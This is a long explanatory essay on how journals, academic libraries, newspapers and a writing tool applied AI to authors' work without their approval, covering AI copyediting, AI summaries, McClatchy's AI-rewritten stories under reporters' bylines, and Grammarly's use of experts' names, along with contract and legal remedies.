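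The tool also reworded quotations and changed the meaning of at least one. Rettberg could consent only to changes in her own sentences, and if she had missed these edits, she would have misquoted other people under her own name. Locking the quotations first would have prevented this, and Rettberg thought a decent copyediting tool should be able to recognize a block quotation and skip it.

Her paper was about how generative AI makes people's writing more alike. She found a few of the edits good but considered the exercise a huge waste of time. One author's bad experience can't show how often Paperpal makes such mistakes, and some of the trouble may have come from the journal's settings, since the product also offers British spelling. Still, her case shows how much work approval can involve, since checking 300 edits at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes.

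### The Journal of Human Evolution

On December 26, 2024, the editors of the *Journal of Human Evolution* announced that all but one member of its editorial board had resigned. They had many complaints about the publisher, Elsevier, including high fees and the loss of their copy editor. In a passage that the news site Retraction Watch reproduced, they said Elsevier began using AI in production in the fall of 2023 "without consulting or informing the editors".

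Accepted papers had capital letters in the names of countries, archaeological sites and geological epochs, and italics in the names of species, but the proofs came back without either. The editors needed six months to get this fixed. They said AI processing was still in use and regularly changed the meaning as well as the formatting of papers, so authors and editors had to check proofs extensively.

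A capital letter can affect a claim in this field, because geologists write "Early Pleistocene" for a formally defined interval and "early Pleistocene" for a looser one. But the editors gave no example of a changed claim in their passage about AI, so that part of their complaint is harder to assess than the part about missing capitals.

Retraction Watch's *Elsevier denies AI use in response to evolution journal board resignations* (2025) quotes the company's response: "We do not use AI in our production processes." Elsevier said it had tried a new production workflow, which accidentally introduced the formatting errors, and had returned to the old one earlier in 2024. Both sides therefore agree that Elsevier's production process damaged the papers, but disagree about whether AI was responsible and whether the problems continued.

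In Science Friday's *Why Editors At Scientific Journals Are Resigning En Masse* (2025), Andrea Taylor, one of the two editors-in-chief who resigned, recalled an online meeting in fall 2023 at which Elsevier told her and her co-editor that the errors were somehow related to AI software it was trying to train. Taylor accepted that they might have been misinformed, or that Elsevier might have used AI and then stopped. She also agreed that the worst problems had ended within six months.

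NeuroDojo's *Elsevier turns generative AI loose on manuscripts for no discernable reason* (2024), a blog post with later updates, notes that when the magazine *Science* asked about the dispute, Elsevier again blamed a trial of a new system but didn't repeat its denial that it had used AI. The omission is suggestive but doesn't prove much. Elsevier and the editors may also have meant different things by "AI". The blogger assumed that the editors meant generative AI, but their statement about the proofs mentioned only AI, and software can reformat a manuscript using machine learning without an LLM.

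The people in charge of the journal couldn't find out for certain what was altering its papers, so authors had even less chance of finding out. Taylor thought the more important question was why nobody had checked the proofs before sending them to authors.

In its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, Elsevier lists proof preparation and copy editing among the tasks for which its teams use AI tools. Elsevier could have started after its January 2025 denial, so the policy doesn't show that the denial was false. The policy gives authors only general notice. Elsevier says that its use of AI varies by journal and refers questions to the journal, but it doesn't name its copyediting tools or offer authors a way to opt out.

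Elsevier asks authors to be much more specific about their own use of AI, including which tool they used. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), which announced the new rules on Elsevier's site for authors, explains those duties in some detail but doesn't mention the company's own copyediting. The paleoanthropologist John Hawks had complained about the same imbalance when the board of the *Journal of Human Evolution* resigned. In *A sad end for the Journal of Human Evolution*, he advised the journal's recent authors to post preprints so that readers could still find the version from before any AI editing. This seems sensible for any author, because a preprint is dated public evidence of what she wrote, even though it won't correct the published article.

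### Complaints about Straive

The philosophers' discussion on Daily Nous about the production company Straive suggests that journal editors know little about production. It consists of anecdotes, many of them anonymous, and people whose proofs were fine had less reason to comment. Jeffrey White, who handles submissions for the Springer Nature journal *AI & Society*, wrote that editors aren't given a choice about using Straive. He had sent feedback about a series of errors and received no response. Neither Straive nor Springer Nature replied in the discussion.

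An author can get the blame for a mistake that someone else's software made. When White first noticed the errors, it was natural to assume that authors had used LLMs to write their papers and reference lists. Many editors now treat a garbled reference as a sign of careless AI use, so the mistake could make the author look dishonest as well as sloppy.

Approving the proof didn't always protect authors from errors either. A postdoc described double-checking the final proof of an article for *AI & Society*, then finding new errors in the version published a few days later. Some references were missing, and others had been added to the end of the list. More than five weeks and several reminders later, the article was still unchanged. A commenter who had worked on a Springer Nature journal suggested asking for a formal correction stating that the errors arose in production, which the publisher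 would link to the article.

Some of Straive's errors predate today's LLMs. The co-editor of an Oxford University Press volume said that in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, they asked Straive to change the heading "Chapter 3.4" to "Chapter 4" and got back "Chapter 3.4: Chapter 4". The co-editor suspected an earlier form of AI, but an overstretched typesetter or a crude conversion program could have produced the same result.

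The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that an ordinary chatbot asked to copyedit a paper would produce much better work than the proofs people were describing. If so, the production company might improve its proofs by using a newer model, though someone would still need to check the output. Louis deRosset reported that the publisher Wiley's typesetting also seemed automated, but that Wiley had been great to work with.

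### Three measurements instead of 51

Madison Williams-Hoffman was a doctoral student when she published her first article as lead author, in Elsevier's *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity* in September 2024. It was about radioactive particles left by British atomic tests in the 1950s in the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. Her team collected 11 samples of seabed, divided ten into 50 smaller batches, and measured the plutonium in each batch. The last sample, from well away from the test sites, served as a control and brought the total to 51 measurements.

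Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that Williams-Hoffman found an AI-generated question-and-answer section on her article's web page the following March, immediately below the abstract. According to this section, her study was based on three measurements. The AI had apparently mixed up her methods with those of earlier research she had cited. Three measurements couldn't have supported her conclusions, and she said that she would "toss" any paper in her field that had analyzed only three samples, so a reader who believed the AI's account would have had good reason to dismiss her article.

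Nobody had told her about the section, so she didn't know how long it had been there. It took her several weeks and many messages to get the number corrected. Elsevier later deleted the whole section, again without telling her. A colleague who studies the effects of bushfires found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers. He contacted the journal's editorial department but never got an answer.

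Elsevier told Times Higher Education that the section was part of a short test, carried out "with human oversight", and that it had removed the questions and answers when the test ended. It said it had clearly marked them as AI-generated, invited users to rate them, and linked to the sources so that users could check the answers.

These measures were all for readers. A label can make readers more careful, and a link lets them find the correct number if they suspect an error. But Williams-Hoffman would have spotted the mistake immediately, and Elsevier had published her article only months before, so it presumably still had her email address. "With human oversight" means little unless somebody compares each answer with the article, and anyone who did that carefully should have noticed the difference between three and 51.

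The timing was also unlucky for her, because a paper is most likely to be read and cited in the first months after publication. Deleting the section did nothing for people who had already read it.

### The ACM's summaries

In December 2025, the ACM, a professional society that publishes much of computer science, added AI summaries to article pages in its Digital Library. The pages opened on the AI summary, and readers had to click a tab to see the authors' own abstract. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, criticized this on social media, and many other authors joined in.

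The ACM soon made the authors' abstract the default again. In *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, Nelson (2026), who sits on the Digital Library's board, called the original arrangement "a terrible idea". He wrote that the board had not known about it in advance, and guessed that it might have been an oversight by an ACM employee or an engineer at Atypon, the company behind the platform.

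*Evolving the ACM Digital Library* (Davidson and Graves, 2026) gives the society's own account of the summaries. Jack Davidson, who chairs the library's board, and Wayne Graves, the library's director, explain that the summaries use less technical language than abstracts and are meant to help readers find articles and decide whether to read them. This is a reasonable purpose, because authors write abstracts mainly for their colleagues, and a student or programmer may find them hard to follow.

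Davidson and Graves report that many users found the summaries useful, but they give no figures. Other users questioned the summaries' accuracy or asked why an article with an abstract needed one. Davidson and Graves don't mention that the summaries initially took the abstract's place. The omission is odd because they also call the library the "authoritative long-term record" of its authors' work, and such a record shouldn't open with a description the author has never seen.

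In response to the complaints, the ACM added disclaimers and a way for users to send feedback, and changed how it generates the summaries. Each summary now shows the date it was generated, so an author can tell whether it has been replaced since she complained. But Davidson and Graves don't mention a deadline for corrections or any step at which authors see a summary before it is published.

The number of papers makes this more serious. Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, announced that SciSummary had become the library's default provider of summaries and was processing more than 300,000 papers. Heckel described the summaries as accurate, but the announcement was a vendor's advertisement for its own product. If one summary in a hundred had an error as bad as the one about the Montebello Islands, 3,000 papers would be affected.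 One person checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would need about 12 years of full-time work, whereas an author with ten papers could check hers in under an hour.

### Are experts too hard on summaries of their own work?

Nelson thinks authors' hostility has less to do with errors than one might expect. Most authors don't mind if software translates their papers, extracts the citations or suggests keywords, even when it makes mistakes, but they object when it writes something that competes with the abstract. He compares this to the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that people find an artificial figure creepy when it looks almost but not quite human. He argues that once authors know an AI wrote a summary, they will find fault with its phrasing even if they can't find a real error.

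He adds that authors test the summaries on their own papers, which they know better than anyone, so an AI summary can at best match what they wrote. The same authors may find papers in other fields needlessly hard to read, and be grateful for a summary. Nelson, who hadn't studied biology since high school, tested the summaries of a biology preprint on bioRxiv, a server that has offered AI summaries at different reading levels. The abstract was 219 words long, the "expert" summary 107 and the "general" one 88. Nelson found both summaries easier to follow than the abstract.

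He concludes that the ACM should offer several summaries for different readers, such as high school students, instead of a single one that rivals the abstract. The AI would then write summaries that most researchers don't write and may not be good at writing.

Nelson's explanation of the backlash is plausible, though he bases it on social media posts and acknowledges that satisfied people rarely post. It explains some complaints much better than others. An author who dislikes a summary's rhythm may only be reacting to the idea of an AI summary, but Williams-Hoffman objected to a wrong number, which would be an error to any reader.

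The comparison with other fields is also less favorable to AI summaries than it looks. Nelson borrows it from the "Gell-Mann amnesia effect", the novelist Michael Crichton's name for the mistake of noticing a newspaper's errors about your own subject and then trusting it on everything else. The other articles presumably contain errors too, but the reader can't see them. Nelson more or less concedes this about the biology summaries, which he guessed were good while admitting that he had nothing to evaluate them against.

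Checking a summary's accuracy takes someone who knows the paper, though outsiders can judge whether it is readable. A summary for high school students will probably attract fewer complaints from authors because it doesn't compete with their abstracts, but its readers are the least able to notice an error. It also has to simplify the paper, and in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, LLMs often broadened claims even when they were only summarizing. Authors therefore have more reason to check these summaries than ones written for their colleagues.

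### Policies and contracts

Springer Nature's promise about AI summaries is stronger than Elsevier's defense of its test. The publisher says in its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* that some of its journals and books use AI to produce "accessory content", such as key points, glossary terms and plain-language summaries, and that this content is always "edited and fact-checked by the author and/or editor". The "and/or" allows an editor to check the content alone, and an editor may catch a wrong number but can't agree to the wording on the author's behalf.

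It isn't clear how far this promise extends. *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process* (2026), a March press release, announced the rollout of AI-generated research summaries and a chat tool inside papers. It promised human oversight in general terms but didn't mention any check by authors. It also reported that nearly 60 AI tools helped handle more than 1.5 million papers in 2025. That figure includes tasks such as screening papers and choosing reviewers, so it doesn't show how many authors' words AI has changed.

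The guidance is also vague about production. Springer Nature promises to declare on the article itself any "substantive" use of AI beyond accessory content. The promise comes in an answer about supporting editorial content, and the guidance doesn't mention typesetting or proofs, so it is unclear whether a contractor's AI copyediting is covered, though an author might reasonably expect it to be. Springer Nature does say that when authors, reviewers or editors use AI for "extensive copy editing", this calls for caution, human oversight and disclosure.

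Taylor & Francis's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists copyediting and proofreading among the tasks that AI can automate with human oversight, and names Paperpal as a tool the publisher uses to support language editing. An author who reads this before submitting learns which product may edit her paper, but not whether it will, or whether anyone will reject bad edits before she sees them.

Authors can also give consent through terms they don't read. Blackwell and Swenson-Wright (2024), in *Editing companies are stealing unpublished research to train their AI*, looked at the "author services" that publishers sell to researchers, such as improving the English of a paper before submission. They wrote that publishers avoid naming the firms that do this work. Under most of those firms' terms of service, authors unwittingly let the firms keep their papers indefinitely and use them to develop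 new products. Swenson-Wright is a freelance editor who competes with such firms. The two were mainly worried about firms training AI on unpublished ideas. Permission to train a model on a paper is separate from approval of a reworded sentence, and an author may have given that permission without considering either.

They proposed that publishers name their editing companies, that the companies disclose which AI tools they use on a client's paper, and that authors be able to choose between fully human editing and a cheaper mix of human and AI editing. A journal could offer a similar choice for copyediting. This would probably cost more than posting a sentence on a web page, but authors who got AI editing would have chosen it.

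Davidson and Graves published their open-access article under a Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone adapt a work if they credit its author and indicate that they made changes. Researchers often choose this license so that others can reuse their work, or accept it because a funder requires it. Like the Knopf clause, it permits new versions that the author hasn't seen. A publisher relying on such a license may not need to ask the author about a summary, but asking would still be the easiest way to find out whether the summary is right.

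### Ways of asking authors

Authors can have a say over AI summaries in several ways, which differ most when the author doesn't answer.

| Design | What the author decides | If she never answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Whether to allow a summary | There is no summary |
| Opt-out | Whether to refuse one | The summary appears, and she may not have read it |
| Author-editable | The wording, once it is online | The AI's wording stays |
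| Proof approval | The wording, before it goes online | The publisher has to leave it out or publish it unapproved |

Suppose a library emails authors about publishing AI summaries of their 300,000 papers. Authors agree for 20% of the papers, refuse for 5%, and don't reply for 75%. The library would publish 60,000 summaries under opt-in and 285,000 under opt-out. The authors' views are the same in both cases, but opt-out counts silence as consent. Under either system, authors can approve a summary only if the email includes it.

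"Opt-in" can also refer to a choice made by someone other than the author. EBSCO (2024), which runs research databases, announced that its AI Insights feature would be off by default and that its customers, which are libraries, could decide whether to turn it on. A library may have good reasons to want the feature, but its choice isn't evidence of what the authors want.

*Article Summaries* (2025) describes how HeinOnline, a legal database with more than two million law journal articles, assembled a focus group of authors and librarians before launching AI summaries of the articles. Many of the authors checked summaries of their own work and gave detailed feedback. This is a good way to find out what kinds of mistakes the system makes, and it takes much less work than writing to every author. But it tests the system only on a sample, and authors outside the group have neither seen nor approved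 the summaries of their articles.

HeinOnline labels each summary as AI-generated, dates it and lets users report errors. However, it inserts the summary into the article's PDF, right after the citation page. If an author later gets a mistake corrected, PDFs that readers have already downloaded will still contain the old summary. A publisher that wants to rely on corrections would do better to keep the summary on the web page, where it can correct the text for everyone at once.

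Nelson favors letting people edit the summaries as they would a Wikipedia page, and suggested that editing might be limited to logged-in authors. Williams-Hoffman could then have changed "three" to "51" in a minute instead of spending weeks. She would still have had to find the box first, so the system would also need to notify authors. Co-authors might disagree about the wording, and some authors would no doubt make their results sound better, so the page should show who changed what.

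Nelson also wondered whether editing might be a feature of the library's paid Premium edition. That would be a mistake, because authors outside the more than 3,100 institutions that get Premium through their publishing agreements with the ACM might have to pay to correct the society's description of their own research.

Proof approval gives the author the most control, and it needn't add much work for new papers because she is already reading a proof and answering queries. The publisher could attach a 200-word summary and ask her to correct it. She might miss errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, but a wrong sample size in a short text about her own study should be easier to find than one bad edit among hundreds. The publisher would have to ask her again whenever it generated a new summary with a different model.

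None of these approaches works for authors who can't be reached. Nelson points out that one of the ACM's journals dates back to 1954, and that neither opt-in nor opt-out deals adequately with older papers. Many of their authors have died, retired or changed their email address. Under opt-in or strict proof approval, these papers would get no summaries, although summaries may be most useful for them, since their vocabulary is dated and some have no abstract. Under opt-out, they would all get summaries, but authors who can't be reached would never see them, even though they are best placed to find the errors.

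For older papers whose authors have died, a publisher could show the abstract first, if there is one, then the AI summary with a note that no author has reviewed it. For the most widely read of these papers, it could ask another specialist to check the summary. The specialist can't consent for a dead author but can catch errors, such as a summary that reports three measurements when the study had 51.

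Approval is harder still for a chat tool inside a paper, like the one Springer Nature is introducing, because it writes a new answer for each reader and nobody can approve the wording in advance. An author could instead give the publisher something like Rudkin's contract, listing the claims that the answers must not make. The publisher could then ask the tool a few hundred likely questions and send the author any answers that made those claims.

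## Newsrooms that put reporters' names on AI versions

Reporters usually have less say than scholars over what happens to a published article, because the newspaper employs them and owns what they write. The best-documented dispute is at McClatchy, a chain of about 30 American newspapers. In early 2026, it began using an AI tool to turn its reporters' stories into new articles, and at some papers it put the reporters' names on the results.

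### The content scaling agent

McClatchy calls the tool a "content scaling agent". The company built it on Anthropic's Claude, so it is both a tool maker and the operator. TheWrap obtained screenshots of the tool and accounts of a staff meeting about it on March 17. The process has four steps:

1. An editor or reporter enters the web addresses of one or more stories from McClatchy's sites.
2. They choose up to five target audiences, a length of 200 to 1,500 words, and a format. The formats include a bulleted "What to Know" summary, a video script, and an explainer with phrases meant to do well on Google.
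3. Claude writes the new version in the newspaper's house style.
4. Someone on the staff reviews it before publication.

In April, for example, Howard Cohen of the Miami Herald wrote nearly 1,100 words about the scales at Publix, a Florida supermarket chain. Shoppers have weighed themselves on the scales for decades, and Publix might be retiring them. Eight days later, the Herald published a 212-word bulleted version with a link to Cohen's story and a note about AI.

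Versions for a particular audience can differ more from the original. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee and vice chair of its union, told CapRadio that a story about a change in the city's school district might get a new headline and an angle aimed at parents. Even if the new version is factually correct, the reporter may not agree that its angle is the most important part of the story.

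### Why management wanted the names

Management wanted more articles from the same reporting. Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff that the tool could find "new audiences, angles and entry points" and that some of its versions were better than the originals. A busy reader may well prefer a 212-word article about supermarket scales to one of 1,100 words.

McClatchy was also losing readers. In November, executives told staff that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). Traffic might have fallen further without the tool, so these figures don't show that it failed.

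Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, argued for using reporters' names to give them credit. She said that labels such as "AI-produced" played down the "blood, sweat and tears" of the reporting, and that the tool only reformatted the work. Nelson gave the more commercial reason that the names would show "authority" to Google.

Vetter had a point, because the facts in the short Publix article came from Cohen's reporting. But a byline also credits someone with the writing. Lange told The New York Times that putting reporters' names on stories they hadn't written "in itself feels like a lie". NewsGuild, the union that represents many American journalists, reprinted the remark in its *Newsletter*.

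Nelson's argument about Google supports the reporters' case more than his own. A name has that value because people take it as a sign that a reporter stands behind the article. Lange told CapRadio that McClatchy was "banking on using our credibility" to support a tool the reporters didn't believe in.

The argument for a byline is much stronger when a reporter has rewritten the AI's draft. Vetter said that reporters at the Wichita Eagle and Raleigh's News & Observer chose to put their names on articles they had substantially reworked. Those reporters had read the words and accepted them as their own, much as a ghostwriter's client does. Vetter added that the company might not need to label these articles as AI-assisted, but the reporters' approval doesn't settle whether readers should be told that AI was used.

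Some of the reporters' objections had little to do with bylines. Lange, who covers traffic deaths and interviews victims' families, found it "revolting" that her employer might feed their stories to a chatbot.

### Three papers and three labels

In spring 2026, the label on an AI version depended on which McClatchy paper published it. TheWrap and Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) recorded these examples:

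| Newspaper | Reporters' position at the time | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania | No union | "Reporting by" the reporter, "Produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Union contract covering control of bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | Union contract with a right to withhold a byline in protest | "Edited by" an editor, "story produced with AI assistance" |

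The AI did the same kind of work at all three papers, but the labels differed because the reporters' contracts differed. Vetter told the March meeting that if reporters had no contractual right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". If they had that right and used it, McClatchy would still publish the new version, without crediting them.

Reporters at the Bee used that right within days. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the newsroom learned of the tool only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of their story. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that Lange heard about it on March 20. A week later, 31 of the union's 35 members sent management a letter withholding their bylines from anything the tool produced. The executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed on April 1 that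 the paper would respect their decision.

At the Centre Daily Times, reporters had no such right. According to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*, the paper first published the AI versions under a generic AI byline, and McClatchy started using real reporters' names in February. A few of the journalists began discussing a union in late April, after reading that colleagues elsewhere were refusing, and all seven had signed up within two weeks.

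The Herald's label seems the most accurate, because it credits the reporter with the original work and the AI with the new version. "Produced with AI assistance" is vaguer, and beside "Reporting by" it could suggest that the reporter wrote the article with some help. The Bee's label respects the reporters' refusal, but readers can't tell from it whose reporting they are getting. Any label also depends on someone adding it. After an April 7 update, the tool no longer automatically put an AI disclaimer on its Google-optimized explainers, so staff had to add one by hand.

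### Owning the story

Vetter defended reusing reporters' stories by saying "we have every right to use their work" and "it belongs to us". She was probably right about copyright, since in the United States an employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their jobs and can make new versions of it.

But a byline tells readers who wrote an article, and owning the article doesn't make the byline accurate. If the Herald had asked a trainee to rewrite Cohen's story, it would have owned both versions, but Cohen wouldn't have written the second one. The same applies when Claude does the rewriting. The copyright also covers only the story, not the reporter's name, so McClatchy needs some other basis for using the name on something new.

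McClatchy's own policy implied that owning the stories didn't settle whether it could use reporters' names on the new versions, since Vetter distinguished between reporters who could remove their bylines and those who couldn't. At the papers where reporters could refuse, McClatchy could still publish the new version without their names.

### A mistake that the reporters missed

In April, the Bee used the tool to produce an article about allegations of sexual assault against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that one sentence conflated the experiences of different women who accused him. Under McClatchy's policy, the reporters whose work it was based on had reviewed the article before publication, but they missed the mistake.

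McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". According to Lange, it isn't supposed to use anything except the stories it is given. That restriction may keep out claims from elsewhere on the internet, but it can't stop the AI from mixing up claims within the stories. The original reporters may find these mix-ups especially hard to notice because they remember reporting every detail. Columbia Journalism Review suggested that reporters might also miss them because the tool had given them an extra layer of checking.

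The Bee removed the sentence after someone noticed the error but published no correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, said "our journalists reviewed this article before publication and confirmed it was factual". He explained the change by saying an editor had found it "unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a certain statement was attributed to".

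By Farmer's account, the sentence was ambiguous rather than false. That would still be a serious fault in an article about sexual assault, where readers need to know which woman said what. Farmer also cited the reporters' review as evidence that the article was accurate, so reporters still had to vouch for the text even though most of those at the Bee had refused to put their names on such articles.

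Bloomberg News, which began adding AI summaries to its articles in early 2025, has been more open about its mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg's Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections* reports that Bloomberg has had to note on multiple articles that the summaries were wrong. Such a note also protects the reporter, since readers can see that the mistake was in the summary and not in her article.

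### Names on articles the reporters never saw

The Bee's reporters at least had a chance to read the Swalwell article, but Kaitlin Durbin, who covers government for Cleveland.com, was on her honeymoon when the site published a story under her name about a county law director stepping down. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* that the story came from the site's "Express Desk", which uses AI tools to help produce articles that staff are supposed to review and edit.

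Durbin wrote on September 7 that she "did not write or review a word of" the story and that it didn't draw on her past reporting. She asked, "Does Cleveland.com think they just own my name now?" The site removed her name and added a note: "A reporter's byline was added to the story in error."

Durbin objected to the byline, not the facts, so correcting the byline was the right remedy. The note doesn't explain how her name got there, but it may have been an editor's mistake or a default setting in the publishing software. Either way, the site could prevent a repeat by setting the software to require a reporter's confirmation before publishing an AI-assisted story under their name.

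Ben Touati's case looks much less like a slip. Touati wrote for the German edition of Esports Insider, a gaming site. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that Touati worked for Clickout Media, which earns money from links to online casinos. Touati lost access to Clickout's systems on March 9, and the job ended two weeks later.

In late May, he found five articles on the site under his name that he hadn't written. They had appeared on successive days, before working hours, and contained odd tags that convinced him an AI had produced them. On June 2, he filed a claim under the GDPR, the European data protection law, for misuse of his personal data. The articles stayed online, but under someone else's name.

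Press Gazette published Touati's story on July 9. About five days later, the German site, which had been offline, reappeared with 28 articles under his byline. All were about casinos, though Touati had taken the job partly to get away from writing about gambling. One was headlined as a test of online baccarat casinos.

The 28 articles showed last-updated dates between May 15 and July 14, so parts of them may be older. Touati responded that "every change happened while I was locked out". Clickout told Press Gazette that it uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits". *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that by October Clickout was also denying that it owned Esports Insider, though several employees said that Clickout ran the site.

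If AI did write these articles, they weren't really versions of Touati's work, because he had never reported the stories. McClatchy could at least argue that its reporters deserved credit for their reporting, but that argument didn't apply here or at Cleveland.com.

### What reporters ask for in their contracts

The most common protection unions have tried to give reporters is advance notice. Mills Rodrigo reports that many NewsGuild contracts require the company to announce new technology ahead of time, normally by 30 days. The company can still use the tool, but the union has time to object before the first article appears.

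Some contracts also require management to bargain over AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights journalists at ABC* describes a contract at ABC News that requires management to give notice of AI systems and bargain over their effects. Politico's management must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect jobs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*.

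Politico's clause was enforceable, but enforcement was slow. In November 2025, an arbitrator found that two of the company's AI products had violated the contract. One had produced unedited summaries of live political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other had written policy reports for subscribers. In May 2026, well over a year after the convention, Politico agreed to shut down the report product and not to revive the summaries.

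A right to withhold a byline protects the reporter more directly, but it works only if she knows about the new version in time. The Bee's clause applies before publication, so it would not have helped someone in Durbin's position. The union at EdSource, which covers education in California, wanted a broader right that would let reporters remove their names from stories that used AI without their consent. The union at The New York Times asked for the same right when AI had been used without the reporter's knowledge.

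EdSource's union also demanded that management get the union's approval before using generative AI tools. That approval would be consent by the staff as a group, so a reporter could still object to how an approved summarizing tool changed her story.

Managers at several outlets argue that it's too early to write such rules into contracts. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that nobody knows how the tools will develop, so companies hesitate to make multiyear promises. The Times also wants flexibility. It has already published a principle that people must guide and review its use of generative AI, but was reluctant to put that in the contract.

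Evans's argument is reasonable for rules about particular tools, which could soon be out of date. It is much less convincing for bylines, because an editor can ask a reporter whether she wants her name on an article whatever software wrote it. A company can also withdraw a policy whenever it likes. In April, during the dispute over its tool, McClatchy removed the public AI guidelines from the Herald's website.

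### How the McClatchy disputes turned out

The unions at the Herald, the Bee, the Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman filed grievances, as did the union representing four McClatchy papers in Washington State. They said McClatchy had broken their contracts by introducing the tool without the required notice. The outcomes don't seem to be public. The unions' clearest gains came in new contracts.

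The Statesman and the Washington papers had been negotiating together since mid-2025. Their reporters already had reason to worry about AI rewriting. *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes an AI test that staff hadn't been told about, which subtly reworded whole paragraphs of a Tacoma story about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar.

The union's January draft required people to direct and review any content "created by Generative AI" before publication. McClatchy wanted to insert "substantially" before "created". With that change, the company could have argued that an article such as the one about the dog, in which the AI had reworded a person's story, didn't need human review.

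The journalists held a one-day strike on May 26, mainly over pay and AI. West (2026), in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*, reports that the two sides had made progress on AI by then but were stuck on wages. On June 29, the union announced that members had ratified three-year contracts, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal with owner* (2026).

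Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) lists the main terms on AI. McClatchy can't publish anything generated by AI without human review, and must tell readers when it uses AI. It also can't impersonate journalists or discipline them for a chatbot's mistakes. The protection from discipline would matter to reporters who miss an error in an AI version, as the Bee's reporters did.

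The contracts also limit the use of AI to do union members' work. Salish Current says such use requires the members' "direct control", while The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) refers to "direct oversight from union journalists". A reporter who controls the new version can presumably reject a sentence, which comes close to a right of approval, but oversight might mean only that some union member reads the new version.

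The Centre Daily Times staff got their first contract in August. NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract* reports that they can now withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories "without penalty", and that McClatchy must give them at least 30 days' notice of major technological changes. The phrase "without penalty" addresses a worry that Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Statesman, described in the spring. Managers there tracked page views, and reporters feared falling behind if they kept their names off the AI versions. A reporter who signs because of that fear has consented only in a weak sense.

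In September, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized journalists and other media workers, including Clark. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* reports that Clark's union planned to go to arbitration if the company used AI to replace them. An unnamed person close to McClatchy's executives told The New York Times that the layoffs weren't about AI.

McClatchy presumably still owns the stories these reporters wrote for it, and an editor could put those stories through the tool. A reporter who has left can't review the new version and, like Touati, may find out about it only by chance. Whether she can still withhold her name probably depends on the wording of her old contract and on whether the union will take up her case.

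## Legal claims open to an expert whose name or words are misused

A reporter may be able to enforce a contract clause about her byline, but most experts have no such contract and must rely on the general law. Some claims depend on whether the expert agreed to the use of her name, and others on whether the words attributed to her are false and damaging. An expert who never agreed can therefore have a strong case even if the advice published under her name was sound. If she did agree, she may have no case over a sentence that misstates her findings without damaging her.

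### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature for paying users. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, describes how it worked. A user who uploaded a draft saw a message that Grammarly was finding experts to review it, then a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments appeared under Angwin's name beside particular passages, including "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a comment brought up a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, and the user could insert an example into the draft.

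Angwin, an investigative journalist, had written none of this. Grammarly also used the names of the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and hundreds of others, some of them dead. Angwin learned of it in March 2026 from Casey Newton's Platformer article, *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. Newton had found his own name in the tool, and he wrote that the advice attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher was nothing like the blunt suggestions she really gives.

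Grammarly stated in a disclaimer that its references to experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement". After the first reports, it also let experts opt out by email. But Defector's *Vindicated At Last In My Years-Long Loathing Of Grammarly* points out that there was no list of the names, so an expert had to sign up and use the tool to see whether it suggested her.

Superhuman announced on March 11 that it was disabling the feature, and Angwin sued the same day. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologized and said the feature had "missed the mark" and was used very little. He also called the legal claims "without merit" and said the company would fight them.

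Mehrotra later defended the idea on a podcast hosted by Nilay Patel, whose name Grammarly had also used. According to The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*, Patel asked three times what Superhuman should pay to use his name, and Mehrotra answered that people whose work is used should get attribution. Attribution is a good principle when an idea comes from a specific book or article that the reader can look up, but "Sharpen the opening" could have come from any editor, so readers had no work of Angwin's to check.

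### The right of publicity

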